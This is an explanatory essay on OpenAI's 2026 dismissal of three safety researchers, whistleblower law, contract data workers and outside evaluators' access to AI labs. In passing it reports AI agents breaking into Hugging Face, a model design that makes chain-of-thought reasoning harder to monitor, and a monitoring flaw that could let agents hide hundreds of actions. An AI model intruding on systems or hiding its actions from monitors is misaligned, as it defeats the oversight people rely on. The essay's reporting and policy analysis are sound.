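Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say they shared no secrets and that the company's reasons were a pretext. Their case resembles that of Ines, whose company said it dismissed her for opening the wrong files, except that here neither side's evidence is public.

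### The proposals on readable reasoning

Since late 2024, many AI models have worked through problems in writing before they answer. Researchers read this writing, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something harmful. OpenAI's staff used it to investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper that urged AI companies to preserve this kind of monitoring. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors.

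By the summer of 2026 the method was becoming less reliable. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, passes information through some of its internal layers more than once before it writes each piece of text, so it can do more thinking without writing it down. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics worry more about future models that take the technique further.

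Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Pachocki, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

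Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face incident and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

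### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source, and its security investigators called in the three researchers and some other employees.

According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, a request that California allows only in certain investigations. On the phones, the investigators saw that some of the researchers had set Signal to delete their messages to Greenblatt automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked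 him out.

Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they were not the source either and don't know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the story undermined their effort to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, though someone else with the same worries might have thought publicity would help. Nobody has publicly identified the source.

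### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. The Journal, which broke the news on 1 October, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A company spokesperson said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". According to KJZZ, OpenAI later told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

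The fullest statement came on 9 October from OpenAI's research leaders, who did not sign it individually. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces it. The leaders said a thorough investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also said the company generally keeps employment matters private.

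A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) notes that the company did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has said little about the dismissals, and nothing that outsiders can check. It may have good reasons, since details could expose the secret it was trying to protect, harm the researchers' reputations or prejudice a lawsuit.

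### The researchers' accounts

**Korbak** says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. According to the post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and he was given no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. He later told the Journal that the company had objected to his contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". The two accounts are compatible, since Greenblatt was working for METR and he and Korbak had used Signal. Korbak replies that talking to METR was his job and that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

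Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any. According to the letter, he checked with his managers throughout and understood that senior people supported his work on an agreement between companies. He and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages.

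Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox so that she could help with recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but it didn't, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and did not share the contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

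The three also mention a rumour inside OpenAI that they had shared a memo written for the board. They say nobody at the company raised this with them before their dismissal.

| Issue | Not in dispute | Disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Korbak and Balesni used it to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI had not approved it | Whether this broke a rule that staff normally followed | What the deleted messages contained, and who else used the app |
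| Outside contacts | Korbak's job included talking to METR | Whether any of the three passed on confidential information | What information OpenAI has in mind |
| The executive's email | Wang had access, and OpenAI doesn't object to that | Whether her conduct justified dismissal | What OpenAI does object to |
| Motive | OpenAI knew about the safety concerns | Whether the concerns influenced the decision | What the people who decided wrote to each other |

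### The letter and the political response

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. On 7 October, the day before they published the letter, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

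They most feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. However, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors' access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day the news broke, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," according to Common Dreams. He was already pressing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. In September his office had published his complaint that the company's answer to an earlier letter was insufficient and left out the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

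On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes their demands. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wanted the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

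OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. It isn't legally required to answer a letter from individual members of Congress, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Democrats will control the House committees from January.

None of the three researchers appears to have filed a lawsuit or announced a complaint to an agency. This is weak evidence about whether they will, because they have about six months from their dismissal to complain to the National Labor Relations Board and generally three years to sue under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. A complaint to the SEC or a private arbitration might never become public.

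California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack rather than the dismissals. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The suit could still matter to the researchers if it makes internal messages about safety public.

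### Three earlier dismissals

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google suspended him that June for breaching its confidentiality policy. He then published transcripts of his conversations with the model, and Google dismissed him in July for persistently violating its employment and data security policies. Lemoine said Google was punishing him for raising ethical concerns. He also told the New York Times that, the day before his suspension, he had given a senator's office documents that he said showed religious discrimination at Google. Giving the office these documents might have counted as a protected disclosure, but publishing the transcripts openly breached company policy. No court appears to have ruled on whether Google dismissed him for breaching its policies or for raising concerns.

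OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner gave his own account two months later, which appears in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He said the company's official reason was that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers, and he insisted that he had removed anything sensitive. He believed the real reason was a memo to board members warning that OpenAI's security was too weak against foreign spies. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. He is not known to have contested the dismissal in court.

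In the third case, which does not involve secrets, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company told her she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text, but OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. No court ruling has followed.

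These cases can't establish a pattern, because journalists are far more likely to write about a dismissed critic than about someone fired for an ordinary leak. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out one difference between 2024 and 2026. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for. Those details made the company look worse, so it may have learned to be less specific.

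### Mixed motives and pretext

In all of these cases the employer cites misconduct and the worker cites a warning, and both can be true. Lawyers call this a mixed-motive case. The leading example involved Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher who told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress and had also made obscene gestures at students. The school board cited both incidents in writing when it refused to renew his contract. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977) the US Supreme Court held that the board could still win if it proved that it would have let him go anyway. Otherwise a worker who expected to be fired could protect himself by speaking out.

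Pretext is a more serious accusation. It means the employer's stated reason isn't the real one. The misconduct may never have happened, or it may be something the employer normally overlooks.

A worker who relies on California's section 1102.5 does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason for dismissal was a pretext. Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint company PPG, reported to its ethics hotline that his manager had told him to mix unpopular paints to the wrong shade. PPG dismissed him, citing poor performance. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that the contributing-factor standard applied, so he did not have to show that PPG's complaints about his work were false.

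The employer also has to justify the dismissal by what it knew at the time. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a secretary who sued for age discrimination admitted that she had copied confidential papers and taken them home. The US Supreme Court held that her employer could not use the copying to justify the dismissal, because it had found out only afterwards. The discovery could still reduce her compensation.

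### The OpenAI case under this test

The researchers would first have to show that they had made a protected report, and this may be their hardest step. No law clearly forbids a company from building a model whose reasoning is hard to read. They would have a stronger case if OpenAI had promised in its published safety framework to keep its models' reasoning readable, because California requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Balesni's discussion with a board member might count as a protected report, but conversations with Greenblatt would not, because the state's laws do not name outside researchers as recipients.

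If a court accepted that discussion as a protected report, the timing would help him, because he lost his job about two months after he helped write the proposal, probably within the 90 days in which California law presumes retaliation.

OpenAI could answer that the three had criticised it for months without being punished. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad to be allowed to say so. The difference in September was that a secret appeared in the press. Hundreds of OpenAI employees (394, according to Korbak and colleagues) had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, so Wang's signature alone is a poor explanation for her dismissal.

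How OpenAI treated other employees could be the most useful evidence. The investigators questioned more people than OpenAI dismissed. If some of the others had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. If an employee who had never raised a safety concern had previously been dismissed for the same conduct, OpenAI's case would be much stronger. Korbak's claim that such messages are common suggests that a court would find people to compare him with, but nobody outside the company knows how it treated them.

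The researchers say they received no written reasons, which an employer can't easily revise later. OpenAI's public explanations have also varied, from sharing information with an outside organisation, to using unapproved channels, to an undisclosed breach that went further. A court may treat changing explanations as a sign of pretext. But an investigation of three people can find several breaches, and OpenAI presumably kept records of what it found. The researchers' claim could fail if those records predate the dismissals and describe a serious leak, or succeed if they focus on the researchers' arguments about METR.

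The deleted Signal messages are harder to weigh. OpenAI could argue that by deleting them, the researchers made it impossible to check what they had told Greenblatt. But OpenAI also can't use the messages to prove that they told him anything secret. A court would probably not penalise the researchers for deleting chats before they had reason to expect a legal dispute.

Each researcher would have a separate claim, and the results could differ. Korbak can point out that his job required him to talk to METR, although that doesn't settle which app he was allowed to use. Balesni has to show that he had permission, and most of the messages that could prove it are probably in OpenAI's Slack. Wang's explanation of the email is easy to check against the IT department's records. But if OpenAI dismissed her for something else, proving that she was right about the email would not be enough.

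### Whether colleagues have gone quiet

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, but it is second-hand. He has an interest in the conclusion, and the people he heard from are anonymous and may not be typical.

Current employees' silence is also weak evidence. thezvi observed in October that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the dispute. Fear would explain that, but so would an instruction from the company's lawyers or a belief that the company was right. Former employees, who have less to lose by speaking, have been outspoken. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, warned staff at every AI company that they could be dismissed at any moment. Her reaction shows how the dismissals looked to people who had left.

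There is still good reason to expect some effect on staff. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have a strong incentive to deny it, so OpenAI's denial can't reassure its staff much even if it is true. An employee deciding whether to message an outside evaluator sees that three colleagues who did similar work lost their jobs and doesn't know which act led to the dismissals, so the cautious response is to avoid any act that might have.

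OpenAI could gather better evidence by comparing the number of safety concerns that staff raised before and after October, or by running the anonymous survey that the Future of Life Institute recommends. METR and the other assessors may notice whether employees have become less willing to talk. OpenAI could also reduce the uncertainty, without saying anything about the three, by publishing the rule they asked for in their letter, which would specify whom staff may contact outside the company, through which apps, and who can give permission.

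## Contract workers and outside evaluators

Unlike the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, contract workers often don't know who dismissed them, because the company that uses their work is seldom the one that hired them. Outside evaluators work for other organisations, but an AI company can still end their access.

### Three companies and one worker

Suppose a biologist named Farah grades a model's answers to questions about pathogens. The AI company pays a vendor for several thousand graded answers. The vendor finds graders through a labelling platform, which signs Farah up as a freelancer and pays her by the hour. She works on her own laptop.

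| | What it can record | What it can do with a complaint | How it can end her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Her exchanges with the model | Look into the danger, or send her back to the vendor | Cancel the project, or ask the vendor to remove her |
| Vendor | Her grades, speed and agreement with other graders | Pass it on, at the risk of annoying a client | Take her off the project |
| Platform | Her hours, her screen and her identity documents | Deal with pay and access | Close her account |

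If Farah complains that the model gives usable answers and she then stops receiving tasks, she may never learn which of the three decided to stop sending them. A retaliation claim depends on who decided and why, so this uncertainty alone could defeat it.

OpenAI tells contract workers to take many concerns to their own employer first. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate", so the employer decides which complaints reach OpenAI. The instruction is in the part of the policy on misconduct, so Farah could argue that she may take a safety concern straight to OpenAI's Integrity Line. A freelancer who has no employer can't follow the instruction.

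### Dismissed by a vendor

GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, supplied workers to rate the answers of Google's AI products. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 of them without warning in August. GlobalLogic paid its own expert raters $28 to $32 an hour, while raters who came through other agencies earned $18 to $22 for similar work. Some workers said the company was punishing them for organising over pay and job security, and two complained to the National Labor Relations Board. One rater said he was told only that the project was winding down. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions.

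Google had made the same argument about the staff of Cognizant, a vendor that supplied workers for YouTube Music. The Board rejected it in January 2024, ruling that Google was a joint employer and had to bargain with their union. Google challenged the order in court. Cognizant's contract then ended, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court threw the case out because there was nothing left to bargain over. A client ruled to be a joint employer can therefore still avoid bargaining by letting the contract expire.

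Sama, an outsourcing company, employed people in Nairobi to remove violent and abusive posts from Facebook. In January 2023 it announced that it would stop this work, and more than 180 moderators sued Sama and Meta over the loss of their jobs. Meta said that it had not employed them and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. A Nairobi judge called Meta the moderators' primary employer in an interim ruling that June, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the case against Meta to proceed.

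Sama's staff had also labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter for ChatGPT. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama disputed the pay figures and said the contract rate also covered its other costs. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. The labellers had no contract with OpenAI, although they were among the first people to see the kind of material the filter was meant to block.

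### Screenshots of a worker's own laptop

In July 2025 xAI told the tutors who train its Grok chatbot to install Hubstaff, which can log the websites and applications they use and take screenshots. Business Insider reported that tutors without a company laptop were told to install it on their personal computers. That September xAI laid off at least 500 data labelers and cut off their access the same day.

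Mercor required some of its contractors to run a similar program called Insightful. David Bevvino-Berv, a contractor who used to work at Goldman Sachs, alleges that it recorded his use of his bank account, health-insurance websites and about 240 other applications. He also claims that nobody "clearly informed" him it would capture anything beyond his Mercor work (Bindley, 2026, *Workers Sue $10 Billion AI Startup for Collecting and Exposing Personal Data*). The risk extends to other companies, since a program that takes screenshots may capture a contractor's work for a second employer.

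In March 2026 attackers reached Mercor's data through LiteLLM, a tool developers use to connect to AI models. The first federal lawsuit, filed on 1 April, alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That is more than the 30,000 contractors Mercor pays, and the plaintiffs include job applicants. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* summarises a complaint filed on 21 April, which alleges that Mercor had gathered in one place workers' recorded interviews, facial data, background checks, bank details and screenshots from personal devices. Hausfeld is one of the law firms bringing that case, so its account is partisan.

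Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 22 April, by Bindley's count. Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach* reports that one of them relies on an Illinois law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Many of these claims may never reach a jury, because Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to individual arbitration, according to *Mercor data breach claim*, a page on which the law firm ClaimsHero seeks clients for such claims.

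Information can also be exposed without an attack. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, another large supplier of training data, had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some named individual workers and marked those Scale suspected of cheating. Strangers could have read about these suspicions even if the workers had never been told of them and so had no chance to respond.

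### Contractors under American law

Federal wage law and the National Labor Relations Act don't cover independent contractors, but a worker isn't necessarily a contractor just because her contract says so. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how she works, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade of her own. A platform that times Farah's work and photographs her screen would struggle to prove the first. The second depends on whether the platform sells training data or only introduces workers to clients, which is how platforms prefer to describe themselves.

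Workers rarely get a ruling on whether they are employees or independent contractors. Several sued Scale AI, saying it had misclassified them as contractors. The US Labor Department investigated the company's compliance with wage law but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

Even if Farah won, she would probably be an employee of the platform, not the AI company. California's section 1102.5 would then forbid the platform from punishing her for reporting a breach of the law. SB 53's wider protection covers only the frontier developer's own employees, so to get it she would have to persuade a court that the AI company was also her employer. The safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have expressly protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who assess catastrophic risks, but SB 53 dropped them.

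The omission is serious because contract workers see things that few employees do. Anthropic gave roughly 50,000 of them access to models with the weapons filters switched off. If one of them noticed that a colleague on the project was collecting weapons recipes, or that the model had improved alarmingly, SB 53 would not clearly protect that worker for telling the attorney general.

New York's section 740 protects contract workers better because it covers people who work as independent contractors for a business. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would protect the raters GlobalLogic supplies to Google, but only if they reported fraud or a breach of securities rules.

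The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would fill most of the gap. It covers contractors, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the June 2026 amendment to the defence bill does too.

### Contractors in Europe

Farah's position is much stronger if she works in the EU, where the Whistleblower Directive protects freelancers as well as employees. OpenAI acknowledges this protection in the EU appendix to its policy.

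A second directive, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, limits how platforms may monitor and dismiss workers. It applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere, as long as the work takes place in the EU. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Its best-known rule requires governments to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform controls her. The platform can rebut this presumption, but it has to provide the evidence.

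Its rules on data protect self-employed workers as well as employees. A platform's automated systems may not:

- collect personal data while the worker isn't working or offering to work;
- process private conversations, including those with other platform workers;
- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- predict whether she will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union;
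- infer her health, political opinions or migration status.

If Farah's tracking program kept running after she finished for the day, the platform would break the first rule. The directive doesn't explicitly forbid taking a screenshot of her bank account during a paid hour, so she would have to argue under the GDPR that the platform didn't need it.

The directive also requires that a human make any decision to close or suspend a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if she asks for a review, answer within two weeks. If GlobalLogic's raters had worked in the EU through such a platform, it would have owed them a fuller explanation than "winding down", and they could have challenged it. However, the rules don't make the AI company justify cancelling the project, and a freelancer generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her government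 has put it into national law. Most of Mercor's recent recruits live in the United States, which has no equivalent rules.

### How evaluators got through the door

METR has described its early testing of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. It worked under confidentiality agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By 2025, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company let evaluators publish freely about models it had released, but pre-release results were covered by a confidentiality agreement or needed its approval.

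Evaluators often have little time and incomplete information, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that this makes evaluation results less reliable. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define "appropriate".

The Hugging Face break-in made outside evaluators' access a public issue. OpenAI first offered the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, two days on site. They eventually spent six days there over three trips, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators a right to publish their key findings without editorial control, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Six technology companies then signed a White House accord that included independent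 assessment but didn't explain how it should work.

In private, however, as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports.

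Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic plans two tiers with less access for other evaluators. Those in the bottom tier, which includes the biosecurity group SecureBio, would do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier would get more information and could publish subject to redactions.

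Before signing up four outside assessors in November, OpenAI ran a smaller pilot in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested its internal monitoring of AI agents for three weeks from 21 July. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions of the pilot. The four assessors include the AI safety company Apollo Research and the research lab Transluce, and thezvi collected their terms.

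| Arrangement | Access | Limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts, and OpenAI devices that never left the building | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no right to disclose redactions |
| Anthropic with METR, October | Close to that of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR may publicly question |
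| OpenAI with Apollo, November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo may explain |
| OpenAI with Transluce, November | Six weeks with selected models and safety tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | Nothing about models used only internally |

The exclusion of model architecture is the most important limit in Anthropic's terms. The company says architectural information carries a high risk of leaking, which is a fair concern. But the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was about architecture. Under these terms, an evaluator could still measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals, but might not learn why that had changed or whether a planned design would make the reasoning less revealing. The exclusion for privileged material could also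 cover more if a company's lawyers ran its investigations of safety incidents.

OpenAI's November terms fall further short of employee-like access. No assessor can read its Slack, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. thezvi welcomes the work but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the assessors get some of the same source code, training data and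 monitoring systems as its researchers, which is far more than METR had with GPT-4.

### Who decides what the public reads

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a cut protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. METR has responded by publishing statements about the redactions. For the Hugging Face report, it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for each kind of cut.

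This works only if the evaluator is allowed to say what is missing, which METR could not do after OpenAI's summer pilot. The evaluator must also be willing to risk losing future access. METR and Redwood admitted that, while drafting and redacting the Hugging Face report, they had weighed the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They stood by the report's conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

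Apollo's terms include an unusual rule that it may not publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule has some justification, since an employee who sees only part of a project can be mistaken. But if a truthful employee's only evidence is what she saw, and OpenAI won't confirm it, the public will learn at most that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

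### Whether the law protects an evaluator who speaks out

Suppose an evaluator embedded at Ines's company confirms that nobody ran the missing test, and the company strikes the finding from his report.

No American whistleblower law clearly protects him if he publishes it anyway. He would break his contract, and the company could sue him over any trade secrets in the text. He is better protected if he reports it to an official, because the federal trade secret immunity and SEC Rule 21F-17 both apply to him even though he isn't the company's employee. Neither helps him if the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law.

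An outside evaluator's staff have even weaker protection from retaliation. American statutes mostly forbid employers to punish their own workers, and these staff work for the evaluator, not the AI developer. In California, the evaluator couldn't dismiss them for reporting a breach of the law, but it would have little reason to. The developer would instead decline to renew its arrangement with the evaluator. SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluator's staff because they aren't the developer's employees, and it is doubtful that the federal bill would cover them, so campaigners want Congress to name evaluators explicitly.

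The EU's Whistleblower Directive comes closest to protecting outside evaluators. It protects both whistleblowers and the organisations they work for, so cancelling an evaluation firm's contract because one of its staff reported a breach could count as retaliation. The report must concern a breach of EU law, however, and an evaluator working in San Francisco couldn't rely on the directive.

Researchers who test public models without an invitation are worse off because they have no contract to negotiate. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) attributes the many flaws that researchers never report to a lack of legal protection and the absence of a system for sharing findings. In September 2026 evaluators published their minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked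 for broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation, all of which a company could already promise by contract.

### Rules for staff who talk to evaluators

An employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a problem also needs protection. At Anthropic, Ines could show a METR employee her results table without breaking confidentiality, because the company has said that its staff should share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category. This permission matters because none of the American whistleblower laws names an outside evaluator as a recipient. If she approached the Apollo assessors at OpenAI and wasn't on the approved list, they would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, so the company would know who had approached them. OpenAI's spokesperson says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that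 a process exists for confirming what they learn informally, but neither would hide her identity from the company.

Companies have reason to control contact with outside evaluators. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The evaluator METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. METR limits its researchers to transcripts from models they have permission to see, and controls which programs can run on their computers, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Labs and evaluators are discussing further measures, including having company employees observe visiting evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from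 working at another at the same time.

Observers would defeat one purpose of the visit, which is to let staff speak candidly. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management, but that staff may also censor themselves during a review. METR's October proposals therefore include private interviews with staff. Homewood and colleagues also suggest a log of the files a reviewer opens, an internal liaison who arranges access, and an initial meeting between reviewers and staff, all of which are compatible with privacy.

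After his dismissal, Korbak called for clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. Most of what such rules need can be inferred from the disputes of 2026. They would list the excluded subjects, name an approved messaging channel and its retention period, and let any employee speak to an embedded evaluator without asking first. The evaluator would keep the employee's name from the company. Someone outside the security team would answer questions about borderline material within a day or two, and the company could not dismiss an employee for following that answer.

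The private channel is the hardest part, because a company that can't read the messages can't check whether someone has sent a design through it. One solution is for the company to provide the channel and keep the messages, but let its investigators open them only if they have evidence of a specific leak and an independent auditor agrees. Evaluators should also be able to use the channel to talk to contract workers. Farah has graded thousands of the model's answers about pathogens, but at present her complaint would have to pass through a platform and a vendor before it reached anyone who could test the model.
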